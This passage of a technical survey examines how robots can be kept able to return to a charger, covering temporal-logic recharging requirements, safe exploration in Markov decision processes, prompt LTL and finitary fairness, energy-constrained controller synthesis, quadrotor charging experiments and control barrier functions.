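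The number k also limits how often others may interfere. If each step takes ten seconds, the robot needs 70 seconds without interference. Nakamura and colleagues suggest enforcing such a limit in software, and their main example, a database that repairs itself after each update, already blocks further updates until the repair is done. They also define supportability, a more general notion that allows up to l exogenous actions among the next k steps. For the robot with the button and l = 1, k rises from 7 to 9, because shutting the door takes one step and pressing the button again takes another.

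To construct K, they find a shortest path from each state to a good state and use its first action. The path has to be shortest (or have minimum total weight) because if K took its first actions from arbitrary plans, even ones with no superfluous steps, the robot could start one plan, switch to another, and go in circles.

In this form, K always directs the agent toward a good state, so the definition describes an agent that returns whenever it can. To describe an agent that is able to return but need not, one can treat the robot's working moves as exogenous. K is then a return rule that the robot can follow when needed, and k-maintainability means that following it gets the robot back to a good state in at most k steps from wherever its work has taken it.

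### Exploring without getting stuck

An agent that is still learning about its surroundings does not yet know which places it can leave. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, usually avoid this problem by assuming ergodicity, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel object that most physical systems would break before they had explored much. For example, a crashed helicopter cannot take off again by itself.

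They therefore require the agent to preserve ergodicity with a chosen probability δ. The agent follows an outbound policy, which determines how it explores, until someone recalls it at a random time T. It then switches to a return policy. The outbound policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

E[Pr(the agent gets home from S_T)] ≥ δ,

where S_T is the state at the time of recall. The average E covers the recall time, chance events and the agent's uncertainty about its surroundings. In their calculations a recall is equally likely at every step, with probability 1 − γ. At γ = 0.999 it comes after about 1,000 steps on average.

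Moldovan and Abbeel give a counter-example to each of three simpler definitions of safety. One of these definitions forbids certain states or actions, but whether an action is safe depends on the whole policy. An action with a small risk of disaster may be acceptable once and still lead to certain disaster if the agent repeats it forever.

The definition above requires a single return policy that works in every world the agent considers possible. Requiring only that each of these worlds has a way back would not be enough, because the agent could know that a way back exists without knowing which of two routes it is. EF c and the other two conditions in the door example do not cover this problem, because they assume that the agent knows the model.

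Finally, one could average all the possible worlds into a single model and check safety there. Suppose a door is either permanently open or permanently locked, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each attempt to open it succeeds half the time, so a robot that keeps trying is sure to get through eventually, but in reality it has a 50% chance of being stuck forever.

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. Moldovan and Abbeel instead enforce a stricter condition that is easier to compute. The condition uses the averaged model but subtracts a penalty for each move whose outcome is uncertain. This makes the agent more cautious than necessary. In one small grid world, the method overestimated the probability of failure by a factor of two.

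They tested it on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. They measured success by the reduction in the entropy of the height map, that is, in the rover's uncertainty about the terrain. Without a safety constraint the reduction was 3,214, because the rover soon got stuck in a crater. With the constraint it was 7,680 at δ = 0.98, 12,660 at 0.90 and 35,975 at 0.70, so in terrain with traps the constraint helps the rover learn more. Planning a step took 1.6 seconds without the constraint and 5.9 seconds at δ = 0.98.

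A robot that is only guaranteed to get home "eventually" may run out of battery first. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a stricter variant that requires a return within a fixed number of steps, but they report no experiments with it.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) achieves similar protection with less computation. The robot is given the result of each move but must learn which moves are safe. It estimates the safety of nearby places from noisy measurements and enters a place only if the place is safe with high confidence, the robot can reach it safely, and the robot can get back from it through safe places. The last condition requires a backward calculation like the inner one for the winning region, starting from the places already judged safe.

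In a simulation on a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, Turchetta and colleagues' method explored over 80% of the safely reachable terrain. A version without the return condition soon got stuck. Another version kept the return condition but ignored slopes, so it treated every place as one it could leave. It drove across the edge of a crater and attempted an unsafe move. The return condition protects the rover only if the rover's model correctly identifies the moves it can make. Turchetta and colleagues prove that the rover stays safe for the whole run with a chosen probability, but in the experiment they used less cautious settings, intended to keep the rover safe in each iteration separately.

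### A return policy held in reserve

Guo and colleagues apply the two-policy idea to missions written in LTL. They model the robot's surroundings as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to one of several next states with known probabilities. Their planner looks for the minimum-cost outbound policy that completes the task with probability at least χₒ, together with a return policy that gets the robot back with probability at least χᵣ when someone requests it.

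The return requirement can also be written as a formula. For a search-and-rescue robot it could be F exit ∧ FG base, meaning that the robot eventually passes through a designated exit and eventually stays at its base. The task might be to keep visiting three regions, GF r₁ ∧ GF r₂ ∧ GF r₃. No single policy can satisfy both formulas, whatever their priorities, because a robot that stays at its base stops visiting the regions. The robot therefore follows the outbound policy for the task and switches to the return policy only on request, which may never come.

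Guo and colleagues put "charging often" in the task, along with collision avoidance and emergency response, rather than in the return requirement. This fits the distinction between the two policies, because a robot can patrol and recharge in the same run, so one policy can handle both, and the robot has to recharge during the mission whether or not anyone calls it back. In effect, they use the first view for charging and the second for going home. The separation isn't complete, however. In their planetary rover study, the task includes GF charge, but the return formula also requires one visit to a charger and then one to an area of interest.

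The planner first computes the return policy, which gives each state s a value v(s), the probability of getting home from there. It then computes the outbound policy under a constraint that, as printed, requires the expected sum of v(s) over all steps of the run to be at least χᵣ. This is too weak, because v is 1 at the base. The first step alone satisfies a bound of 0.9, and the robot could then drive into a pit. Moldovan and Abbeel give the steps weights that add up to 1, which turns the sum into an average over possible recall times. Guo and colleagues report return probabilities between 0.90 and 0.95, so their software may well enforce a stronger constraint than the printed one.

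They simulated a rescue robot in an office of 170 by 80 metres, with debris, one-way doors and stairs that it could descend but not climb. With χₒ at 0.5, raising χᵣ from 0 to 0.9 reduced the average cost over 100 runs from 56.4 to 42.3 and the standard deviation from 21.2 to 5.7. An additional constraint cannot lower the cost of the best plan. The average fell because they assigned a trapped robot the maximum cost for the rest of the run, and fewer robots got trapped. With χₒ at 0.9, they found no solution for any value of χᵣ.

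The direct method becomes slow as the map grows. For a model with 7,000 states, it took about 100 seconds to compute the return policy and 2,000 seconds for the outbound policy. With 30,000 states, it ran out of memory or exceeded 24 hours before it could compute the outbound policy.

Their faster, hierarchical planner works in two layers:

1. It keeps only the states that matter to the formulas, such as exits, medical stations and bases.
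2. For each pair of these states, it computes the best way to get from one to the other and the probability of success.
3. It plans the return on this smaller graph.
4. It computes the legs of the outbound trip in the same way, but drops any leg that would violate the return constraint.
5. It plans the task using the remaining legs.

On an office model with 5,000 states, the hierarchical planner took 36 seconds in total, compared with more than 50 minutes for the direct method. The largest rover model had 300,000 states and 3 million transitions. Guo and colleagues give a planning time of 37.2 seconds for it, but this excludes the 25.1 seconds their table lists for building the smaller graph, so the total is about 62 seconds. Where they could compare the two methods, the hierarchical planner's routes were at most about 5% worse, but they have no proof that this holds in general.

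Guo and colleagues also tested the method on a small ground vehicle in a 5 by 4 metre mock office, with χₒ at 0.75 and χᵣ at 0.95. With the return constraint, the vehicle avoided areas that it could reach only by the stairs. Without the constraint, it reached a medical station through a narrow passage between the stairs and got trapped on the way out. Planning took about 31 seconds with the direct method and 12.5 seconds with the hierarchical one. These are example runs, and they give no success rate for the vehicle.

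### Always able to recharge, but never doing it

One objection to AG EF c is that an agent could satisfy it without ever recharging. For example, if waiting in the corridor uses no energy, the robot can satisfy it by staying parked in cell 3 with 7 units.

If the tree includes only the moves that the robot's program makes, there is one path from (3, 7), on which the robot waits forever, so EF c is false there. If the program always prescribes exactly one move and nothing else affects the run, AG EF c and GF c are equivalent. The objection applies when the program determines which states the robot visits, but the corridor determines what it could do from them. Guo and colleagues, like Moldovan and Abbeel, use "can" in this latter sense, since their return policy is separate from what the robot is doing. The parked robot meets the requirement in that sense.

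The parked robot, however, keeps its 7 units of energy forever. The problem is that it does no work, and the task formula should prevent that. If the task is to keep visiting cells 2 and 5, the robot uses 3 units on each trip between them and has to recharge to remain able to get back to a charger.

If waiting uses charge, as in the original corridor, even an idle robot has to return to the charger. More generally, if every loop away from the charger uses some charge, a robot that always remains able to return will also recharge infinitely often. The objection therefore works only if the robot can go round some such loop without using charge.

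Real robots use some power even while they wait, so loops that use no energy occur mainly in models that leave out the battery. In the road network of Smith and colleagues, no loop uses energy, and AG EF c would allow a route that never visits a charger again. A designer using such a model has to add GF c or include the battery. Enforcing AG EF c during the run would not help, because a shield that blocks only moves that would strand the robot would not make a parked robot move.

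## Third view: the agent must keep enough energy for the way back

Neither GF c nor AG EF c includes energy, so both need the battery to be part of the model. The energy-budget requirement, G (e ≥ d), includes the battery's charge in the formula itself. In the corridor, this means the robot's charge never falls below its distance from the charger. This is a safety property, so a monitor can detect a violation during the run, using only one subtraction per step.

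A deadline also turns the requirement into a safety property. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, in *From Liveness to Promptness*, argue that designers who write "eventually" tend to mean "within some number of steps", and that a liveness guarantee is often unacceptable unless the wait is bounded. They explain that designers leave the number out because it may depend on a system that hasn't been built yet, and because a large number can make the automaton for the specification very large.

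Checking a recharging deadline takes only a clock, but the deadline ignores how fast the battery drains. If a heavy load doubles the robot's consumption, a full battery lasts only five steps, and a robot that has to recharge every ten steps can run out of energy before its deadline. The energy budget can account for the load by requiring e ≥ 2d, but then the robot needs a good estimate of how much energy the way back will take.

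### Why the requirements coincide in the corridor

In the original corridor, "never dead", "never stranded" and "recharges infinitely often" are true of exactly the same runs. Take any infinite run that starts at (0, 10) and obeys the rules:

- If the robot recharges infinitely often, it is never stranded, because a stranded robot never gets back to the charger.
- If the robot is never stranded, it is never dead, because a dead robot is stranded.
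- If the robot is never dead, it recharges infinitely often, because a full battery lasts only ten steps. Consecutive visits are therefore at most ten steps apart.

The implications form a circle, so all three conditions are equivalent.

The conditions still differ in when a violation becomes visible. On the trip to cell 6, the robot is stranded at (6, 4), and its battery is empty four steps later at (2, 0). A monitor that waits for an empty battery raises the alarm when the robot can no longer move. Even a monitor that waits for e < d raises it one step too late, so a controller must calculate the margin before each step. For robots that move continuously, engineers do this with barrier functions, which are best discussed with the energy budgets of real robots.

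### What separates them

The equivalence depends on four facts about the corridor: every step costs energy, death is final, nobody else moves, and chance plays no part.

If waiting uses no energy, the robot can park at (6, 4) forever without dying, even though it is stranded there. A robot that parks forever at (3, 7) is not stranded, but it never recharges. In this case, "never dead" is weaker than "never stranded", which is weaker than "recharges infinitely often".

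Suppose a technician carries the robot back to the charger whenever its battery runs out. The robot can then walk to cell 6, run out of energy on the way back and start again, forever. It satisfies GF c but exceeds its energy budget on every trip. If each rescue is expensive, the designer needs to impose the energy budget.

With the door between cells 2 and 3, a robot at (5, 5) still meets the budget e ≥ d, but whether it gets home depends on whoever controls the door.

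If the door is open half the time, independently at each step, every trip through it carries some risk of stranding the robot, and the chance of being stranded at least once grows with each trip. A robot with unlimited energy would get through with probability 1, but no fixed number of attempts is guaranteed to be enough, so "with probability 1" does not imply "within k steps" for any k.

### A fairness assumption and a finite battery

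Suppose the robot is at (4, 6) and the door is shut. Its margin is 2 and each wait uses 1 unit, so it can wait twice. It walks to the door, reaching (3, 5), and waits there until it has 3 units left. If the door opens by then, the robot goes home through (2, 2) and (1, 1). If the door opens one step later, the robot has 2 units left and needs 3 to get home.

The assumption GF open does not help, because a door that opens a step too late still opens infinitely often. A stronger assumption, that the door always opens within w steps, makes the budget beyond the door e ≥ d + w. A robot that finds the door open on its way out can then go to cell 5 if w is 0, cell 4 if w is 1 or 2, and cell 3 if w is 3 or 4. If w is 5 or more, it has to stay on the charger's side.

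The same difficulty arises in concurrent programs, where a scheduler decides which process runs next. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) notes that if the scheduler can delay a process for an unbounded time, the system generally cannot guarantee a bounded wait. The paper therefore assumes bounded fairness, which also puts a bound on the scheduler's delays.

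### Known and unknown bounds

Bounded recurrence can be written as G F≤k c, where F≤k c means that the robot is at the charger now or will be within the next k steps. This adds no expressive power to LTL, since F≤k c abbreviates c ∨ X(c ∨ X(c ∨ …)) with k nested copies of X. The ten-step trip to cell 5 already satisfies G F≤9 c, because one step after leaving the charger the robot has nine steps to go.

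A designer who does not know k can require that some bound exists, either a single bound for all runs or a bound for each run that may differ from the others.

| Requirement | Bound on the time between charges |
|---|---|
| G F≤k c | The designer fixes k in advance. |
| G Fₚ c (prompt LTL) | One unknown k works for all runs of the system. |
| fin(GF c) (finitary fairness) | Each run has some k of its own. |
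| GF c | There need not be a bound. |

Each row implies the one below it. The last two rows differ because, if we leave out the battery, a robot can stay away for one step, then two, then three and so on. It recharges infinitely often, but no k bounds its absences. The second and third rows differ because a supervisor could pick any whole number n before the run and have the robot recharge every n steps. Each run then has a bound, but no single bound covers all runs.

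Alur and Henzinger's *Finitary Fairness* introduced the version with a separate bound for each run. For a fixed k, the set of runs with gaps of at most k is a safety property, but the union of these sets over all k is not. A run that never visits the charger is outside the union, yet after any finite prefix the robot could still start recharging regularly.

LTL cannot express the union either. If it could, it could also express "infinitely many visits, but no bound". Any satisfiable LTL formula is satisfied by some trace that ends in a repeating loop, so such a trace would satisfy this formula too. Since the trace has infinitely many visits, its loop must contain a charge. The gaps between charges are then bounded, which is a contradiction.

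Alur and Henzinger argue that ordinary fairness is needlessly weak as a description of real schedulers. A deterministic scheduler with finite memory that never neglects a process forever must have some bound on how long it neglects one. Assuming such a bound, which is called finitary fairness, can make a practical difference. When one process may fail, the processes of a distributed system can reliably reach agreement under finitary fairness but not under ordinary fairness.

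Alur and Henzinger show that a finite-state program satisfies a temporal-logic specification under finitary fairness exactly when it satisfies it under ordinary fairness. The corridor is a finite-state system, so assuming some unknown bound on the wait for the door proves nothing new about the robot's survival. For example, a door that opens every ten steps meets this assumption but can still strand a robot that has only enough energy to wait two steps.

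Finitary fairness also excludes random behaviour. If a scheduler chooses between two processes by tossing a fair coin, both run infinitely often with probability 1, but the probability that their waits are bounded is 0. The same is true of the door that is open half the time. *Fairness and promptness in Muller formulas* (Tible, Oualhadj and Varacca, 2022) compares checking that all runs of a system meet a specification with checking that almost all do. The two problems are equally hard for LTL as a whole, but not for a restricted part called the Muller fragment. The paper shows that the prompt version of this fragment does not have the same algorithmic properties.

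Kupferman and colleagues' prompt LTL adds an operator Fₚ to LTL, which requires an event to occur within k steps. A system satisfies a formula if a single k works for every Fₚ in the formula and every run of the system. To find a controller, they let it label each step green or red. They require the colour to keep changing forever and each prompt event to occur within two blocks, where a block is a stretch of steps with the same colour. Both conditions can be written in ordinary LTL, so existing synthesis methods apply. If the resulting controller has n states, no block can be longer than n + 1 steps, because the controller would otherwise repeat a state within the block and could stay in one colour forever. Every wait is therefore at most 2n + 2 steps. Synthesis for prompt LTL has the same worst-case complexity as for LTL.

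### When GF c already implies a bound

A designer who asks only for GF c sometimes gets bounded recurrence anyway. A controller is memoryless if its move depends only on the current state. If a memoryless controller guarantees GF c in a finite game with n states, whatever the environment does, then consecutive visits to a charger are at most n steps apart.

To prove this, suppose that more than n steps pass between two consecutive visits to a charger. The agent then passes through at least n states between the visits. At least one of the n states is a charging state, so at most n − 1 are non-charging, and the agent must enter one of these twice. The environment can repeat the moves it made between the two occurrences. The controller responds as before, because the states are the same, and the agent repeats the loop forever without visiting a charger. This contradicts the assumption that the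 controller forces GF c.

The winning-region calculation gives a memoryless strategy in which the agent always moves to a state that joined the set Y in an earlier pass. So whenever an agent can force GF c in a finite game, it can also force it with a bound. In the corridor, n is 61, and the true bound is 10. The same argument applies to a controller with m memory states, with n × m in place of n.

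The proof fails if the controller relies on a fairness assumption, because an environment that repeats its moves forever may violate that assumption. For example, if waiting uses no energy, the robot can work in cell 5 and satisfy GF open → GF c by waiting at the door, but the door can stay closed for any length of time. The proof also fails if GF c holds only with probability 1, because the bad loop may be possible even if the probability that it continues forever is 0.

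The result also depends on the form of the requirement. An example from Kupferman and colleagues, adapted here to a robot, shows this for FG c. The robot charges for any number of steps, leaves for one step, and then docks permanently. Every run satisfies FG c, but no single k bounds the number of steps before the robot docks permanently across all runs.

### A least safe energy level for each place

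Including the battery's charge in the state turns the corridor's seven cells into 61 states. With thousands of charge levels, this approach takes a lot of computation. Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues instead compute the lowest energy level at which the agent is safe in each place (*Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes*, 2020).

Their model is a finite Markov decision process, like that of Guo and colleagues, but each action in each state also uses a fixed amount of energy. Some states are reload states, where the battery refills completely, and the battery has a fixed capacity. The controller must make sure that the energy never drops below 0 and that the agent visits a set of target states infinitely often with probability 1. The second condition is called a Büchi objective, and it has the same GF form as the recharging requirement. The algorithm works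 as follows:

1. For each state s, find the least energy x(s) that is certain to get the agent to a reload state in one or more steps. Start with x(s) = ∞ everywhere and repeatedly replace x(s) with the smallest value, over all actions a, of cost(s, a) + max x(s′). The maximum covers every possible next state s′, however unlikely, and a next state that is a reload state counts as 0. The values settle after at most as many rounds as there are states.
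2. Stop counting a reload state as one if its x(s) exceeds the capacity, because an agent that charges there cannot be sure of reaching another charge. Then repeat the first calculation, since other states may have relied on that charger. When no more reload states drop out, the values are the least safe levels. States with values above the capacity are unsafe at any charge.
3. Find the least energy with which the agent has some chance of reaching a target safely. The agent picks an action and hopes for one particular outcome. It needs enough energy to continue towards the target if that outcome occurs, and at least the safe level after any other outcome.
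4. Drop every reload state from which even a full battery gives no such chance, and repeat until none drops out.

In the corridor, the first calculation gives the value d at distance d from the charger, so the agent needs energy e ≥ d there. Step 2 removes the charger at the bottom of the one-way ramp, which the outer calculation for GF c also removed.

Blahoudek and colleagues illustrate the last two steps with a junction in a model whose capacity is 20. One action leads from the junction to a charger and uses 2 units. The other uses 5 units and reaches the target with probability ½, but if it fails, the agent will have used 10 units in total by the time it gets to the charger. The controller chooses the second action if the agent has at least 10 units and sends it to the charger otherwise. After recharging, the agent returns to the junction with 19 units and can try again. It never runs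 out of energy, and it reaches the target with probability 1. If an opponent chose the outcomes, the agent might never reach the target.

The same reasoning applies to visiting the target infinitely often. An agent that uses energy on every loop has to keep recharging, and each recharge gives it at least some fixed chance of another visit. Blahoudek and colleagues assume that every loop uses energy, which was not true in the corridor, where the agent could wait without using any. They consider this assumption natural because real systems use energy even when idle, and say that they restrict the proof to this case for simplicity.

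Chance therefore affects the two conditions differently. Running out of energy takes only finitely many steps, so if it can happen at all, it has a positive probability. Requiring that it never happen is therefore the same as requiring that it happen with probability 0. However, there may be no fixed number of steps within which the agent always reaches the target. In *Reconciling Rationality and Stochasticity*, Randour (2016) gives the example of choosing how to travel to work. Average travel times are a good basis for buying a train pass, but before an important meeting one wants the route with the best worst case. Blahoudek and colleagues use the worst case for the battery and probabilities for the task.

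The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the length of the input, even though the capacity is written in binary. A capacity of a million takes only 20 binary digits, whereas a model with a copy of each state for every charge level would be about a million times larger. The controller is also short to write down, since for each state it needs only a few energy thresholds at which its choice of action changes.

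Because every charge fills the battery, the agent gains nothing by visiting the same charger twice on the way to a target. It also gains nothing by going round a loop between charges. With S states and R chargers, the calculation in step 3 therefore needs at most R + (R + 1)(S − R + 1) rounds, which is 15 for the corridor.

In the older energy models, a move can add any whole number of units of energy, so an agent may have to repeat a loop many times to store enough. Deciding whether an agent can keep its energy non-negative against an opponent is then at least as hard as solving mean-payoff games, in which the players compete over a long-run average. Blahoudek and colleagues describe the complexity of those games as a well-known open problem, and no polynomial-time method was known for them.

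They tested their software on two simulated problems, measuring only computing time. The first was an electric car in Manhattan between 42nd and 116th Street, with real charging stations and energy use based on traffic data. This model had 7,378 states, and including a battery with a capacity of 95 in the states would have raised the number to 527,475. The second was a helicopter that recharges at a Mars rover. With 160,000 states, the computation took no more than seven minutes.

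### A second resource

When a submarine has to renew both its air and its battery, checking each budget separately is not enough. Suppose a submarine in the corridor can carry 10 units of each and uses 1 unit of each per step. The battery charger is in cell 0, and the air supply is in cell 6. At the start, both stores are full and each supply is close enough to reach, so the submarine meets both budgets. But it cannot survive, because the round trip between the supplies takes 12 steps. If the air supply were in cell 5, the submarine could go back and forth forever.

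Randour (2012), in *Automated synthesis of reliable and efficient systems through game theory*, gives an example in which one resource can replace the other. A robotic lawnmower has a battery and a fuel tank, both with unlimited capacity. Each rest at its base takes 20 time units and adds 2 units of fuel, but the battery gains 2 units only if the sun is shining. The mower's options depend on the weather:

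| Weather | Way of mowing | Energy used | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy | On battery | 1 battery | 5 |
| Cloudy | On fuel | 2 fuel | 5 |
| Sunny | Slow | none | 10 |
| Sunny | Fast | 1 battery and 1 fuel | 2 |

Fast mowing is noisy and may wake a cat, which attacks the mower and delays it by 40 time units. The mower must cut the grass infinitely often, never let either store fall below zero, and take less than 10 time units per action on average, whatever the weather and the cat do.

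The controller that Randour presents starts with no battery charge and no fuel. When it is sunny, it mows slowly. When it is cloudy, it uses the battery if there is at least 1 unit, otherwise fuel if there are at least 2 units, and otherwise it rests. It never mows fast, because the cat could interrupt it every time and keep it from ever finishing.

This controller never charges its battery. It rests only under cloud, when the base supplies only fuel, so the battery stays at 0 and the rule about using it never applies. The mower keeps running without recharging one of its two resources, so "never runs out" no longer implies "recharges infinitely often" for each resource. There is also no single minimum safe level, because the mower needs either 1 unit of battery or 2 units of fuel to mow under cloud, and neither is less than the other.

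The time limit is less clear. Under permanent cloud, the mower alternates between 20 time units of rest and 5 of mowing, an average of 12.5 per action. Randour's claim that the average stays below 10 holds only if the weather's moves also count as actions, each taking no time, which would halve the average to 6.25.

The second resource also makes the problem harder to solve. Randour reports that combining several such quantities with a GF goal can require a controller whose memory grows exponentially. The known method for building one can take exponential time.

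### Quadrotors with deadlines

Two experiments at Boston University combined charging with deadlines on real quadrotors. Each used two quadrotors and three charging stations, and only one quadrotor could fly at a time. The planners model each battery's charge as a whole number that rises by 1 for each time unit on a charger and falls by 3 for each time unit in the air. Recharging after a flight of 20 time units therefore takes 60 time units.

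In Vasile and Belta's *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to the Vehicle Routing Problem*, the mission must repeat forever, and each round has its own deadlines for hovering at sites A, B and C. Like Smith and colleagues' method, the planner searches a combined graph for a loop, but this graph also includes battery charge. The planner only has to consider rounds that begin with full batteries, because any plan that works with less charge also works with full batteries. Vasile and Belta prove that this search finds a plan whenever one exists.

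They report one successful trial, in which each time unit was six seconds. The quadrotors finished at C after 38 seconds (deadline 54), finished at A after 57 seconds (deadline 72), and completed the visit to B and the return to C after 156 seconds (deadline 192). The flights took about 170 seconds altogether. The plan then leaves both quadrotors on their chargers for 54 time units, or more than five minutes, before the next round.

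In *Provably Correct Persistent Surveillance for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Subject to Charging Constraints*, Leahy, Zhou and colleagues (2016) repeated a similar mission more often. They flew two rounds 50 times, with planned durations of 69 and 62 seconds. They report that the quadrotors met every deadline, with 3 to 22 seconds to spare at the three main ones. The timing was consistent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 seconds for each part of the flight.

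However, in all 50 runs, the second quadrotor's flight from one charger to its first site took longer than the planner's maximum travel time. The schedule had enough slack to make up for the delay. The proof that the plan meets its deadlines does not cover these flights, because it assumes that travel times stay within the planner's limits.

The schedule also violates the battery model, in which a full battery lasts 40 time units and takes 120 to recharge. In the printed plan, the second quadrotor flies for 40 units, lands, and charges for 1 unit before a flight of 29, which would need 87 units of charging. Later rounds have a quadrotor in the air for 60 of every 62 units, but at three units of charging per unit of flight, two quadrotors can cover at most half the time. The real aircraft could fly this plan because Leahy and colleagues had set the time unit to one second to make the flights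 quick, and the real batteries lasted longer than 40 seconds. The 50 runs are good evidence about the deadlines, but they did not test whether the quadrotors could keep flying the mission on the charge they got.

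## Energy budgets on real robots

Unlike the corridor robot, a real robot moves continuously, and its controller sets a new speed and direction many times a second. A control barrier function enforces the energy budget by limiting how fast the margin may shrink.

### A limit on how fast the margin shrinks

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) surveys the method. It describes the robot by a state x and a command u, and defines the safe states as those where a function h is at least 0. The safe set is forward invariant if a robot that starts inside it never leaves it. Forward invariance is the continuous version of the corridor's invariant.

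For an energy budget, the function is

h = E − E_min − ρ(p),

where E is the stored energy, E_min is the least the battery should ever hold, and ρ(p) is the energy needed to reach a charger from position p. If E_min is 0, this is the corridor's margin, e − d.

Nagumo proved in the 1940s that, for a smooth h, the safe set is forward invariant exactly when h is not falling at any point on the set's boundary. Some later methods required that h never fall anywhere. For an energy budget, that would keep the robot on its charger forever, because every move away from it lowers the margin. Control barrier functions use a weaker condition:

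ḣ ≥ −α(h).

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh for some fixed positive γ. The smaller the robot's margin, the more slowly the robot may then use it up. Even if the robot always uses its margin at the fastest rate allowed, the margin is h(0)e^(−γt) after t seconds, which approaches 0 without reaching it.

The function h is a control barrier function if, in every state under consideration, the robot has a command that meets this condition. Ames and colleagues show that any sufficiently smooth controller that always picks such a command keeps the robot in the safe set, provided the slope of h is not zero on the boundary.

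A separate controller proposes a command u_task for the robot's task. At each instant, a small optimisation finds the command u that minimises ‖u − u_task‖² among those that meet the condition, so the robot carries out u_task unchanged whenever u_task meets it. The calculation is fast enough to run on board. Ames and colleagues describe a self-balancing Segway that used a barrier function to stay upright, and its small computer needed 0.4 milliseconds on average for this kind of calculation.

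### A robot 30 metres from its charger

Suppose a robot is 30 m from its charger, has a top speed of 0.5 m/s and draws 20 W at any speed. At top speed, the trip back takes 60 seconds and uses 1,200 J, or 40 J per metre. The robot's stored energy E must therefore be at least 1,200 J above its minimum, E_min. At a distance of d metres, its margin is h = E − E_min − 40d.

Let v be the robot's speed away from the charger, negative when it moves towards the charger. The margin changes at the rate ḣ = −20 − 40v. Moving away at full speed reduces the margin by 40 J per second, standing still reduces it by 20 J per second, and heading home at full speed leaves it unchanged. These rates are in the same proportion as in the corridor.

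With γ = 0.1 per second, the condition becomes v ≤ (0.1h − 20)/40. If the task keeps telling the robot to move away at full speed, the optimisation gives these commands:

| Margin | Command |
|---|---|
| 400 J or more | 0.5 m/s away from the charger |
| 300 J | 0.25 m/s away from the charger |
| 200 J | stand still |
| 100 J | 0.25 m/s towards the charger |
| 0 J | 0.5 m/s towards the charger |

If the robot has 1,600 J above its minimum at 30 m, its margin is 400 J and the limit starts to take effect. The robot slows down, stops after about 7 seconds at 31.5 m, and turns back. It reaches the charger after 80 seconds, having used almost exactly 1,600 J. At full speed, it could have gone to 35 m and still returned to the charger. A larger γ lets the robot cover most of the extra 3.5 m but leaves it with less energy to spare when it turns back.

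The formula for h was easy to guess here, but Ames and colleagues also give a method for harder cases. The designer picks a backup manoeuvre, such as driving to the charger, and defines h as the lowest value that the protected quantity would reach if the robot started the manoeuvre now. Energy above the minimum would be lowest on arrival at the charger, so h is again E − E_min − ρ(p). The barrier function is thus calculated from a return policy that the robot holds in reserve, as in the safe-return methods of Moldovan and Abbeel.

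### When the calculation is wrong

The guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of how fast the battery drains. If a thick carpet raises the draw to 25 W, the return trip from 30 m away uses 1,500 J. A robot that turned back with a margin of 0 would arrive 300 J below E_min. A large enough E_min can absorb this error, but the error grows with distance.

The robot must also be able to reach the charger by the route it used to estimate the energy needed. If it measures a straight line of 30 m but a wall makes the actual route twice as long, it needs 2,400 J and may have only 1,200 J.

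Finally, the robot needs enough control authority, which means its motors can carry out the commands the condition requires. Ames and colleagues cite as an advantage that the condition drives a disturbed system back into its safe set, but a robot with an energy deficit may not be able to return to that set. At a margin of −100 J, the robot in the example would have to travel home at 0.75 m/s, which exceeds its top speed. Driving home at full speed only keeps the deficit from growing.

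### Survivability constraints and persistification

Magnus Egerstedt, who co-wrote *Control Barrier Functions*, works on long-duration autonomy, in which teams of robots carry out tasks such as environmental monitoring or precision agriculture for much longer than one battery charge lasts. Ames and colleagues use the term "survivability constraints" for the conditions a robot must meet to stay operational. The robots must always satisfy these constraints, and they carry out the task only as far as the constraints allow.

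In their example, six robots spread out over a rectangular area to monitor it. Each robot must keep E − E_min − ρ(p) at or above 0, avoid overcharging and avoid collisions. The monitoring task is also a constraint, but it has a slack variable that lets the optimisation relax it for a penalty, so survival takes priority over monitoring. The energy and collision constraints have no such slack between them, so a robot could be left without a permitted command if an obstacle blocks its path to the charger.

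In *Persistification of Robotic Tasks*, Notomista and Egerstedt (2019) apply the same idea to any task given as a stream of commands. Persistifying a task means replacing each command with the closest one that keeps the battery between a minimum and maximum level. They argue that strategies built around a goal rely on precise models and are not robust enough for long deployments.

Their energy model has no explicit cost for the way home. It uses a field I(x, t), such as the strength of sunlight at each place and time, and the battery charges wherever I exceeds a threshold. A charging station is a bump in this field. The robot's command does not change the battery's rate of charge directly. It changes the robot's position, which changes the field strength, which changes the rate. Notomista and Egerstedt therefore use two barrier functions in sequence:

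- h₁ = (E_chg − E)(E − E_min), which is at least 0 while the charge is between its limits;
- h₂ = ḣ₁ + γ₁h₁, which is at least 0 while h₁ is not falling too fast.

If h₁ and h₂ both start at or above 0, keeping h₂ at or above 0 does the same for h₁. The command affects h₂ only through the slope of the field, so the field has to slope towards a charger wherever the robot may need one. Where the field is flat between two narrow bumps, the formula gives the robot no direction to move in.

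To allow for errors in the discharge model, they assume that the battery always drains as fast as it would with the motors drawing maximum power. The robot therefore returns earlier than necessary, but extra load on the motors cannot drain the battery faster than assumed.

An energy budget makes the robot return to charge but does not set how long it should stay. A robot that considers only the present instant may leave as soon as its charge is slightly above the minimum. Notomista and Egerstedt add a second, softer condition that drives the charge toward its maximum, with a weight that rises once charging has begun. In a simulated exploration task, the robot with this condition visited the chargers less often and strayed less from its task overall.

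### Finding the way back in an unknown building

A robot exploring a building doesn't know in advance how long its route back will be. *Energy Sufficiency in Unknown Environments via Control Barrier Functions* (Fouad, Varadharajan and Beltrame, 2023) combines a barrier function with a path planner that maps the building as the robot goes. Energy sufficiency here means that the robot never uses more than an allotted amount of energy between charges.

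The planner regularly supplies a path back to the charger. The margin is the energy left in the allotment minus the energy needed to drive this path at a chosen return speed. Until the margin gets close to 0, the robot accepts a new path only if it has enough energy left to drive it. Otherwise, it keeps the old path and extends it to its current position. Once the margin gets close to 0, the path stays fixed and a reference point starts to slide along it towards the charger. The robot has to stay close to this point.

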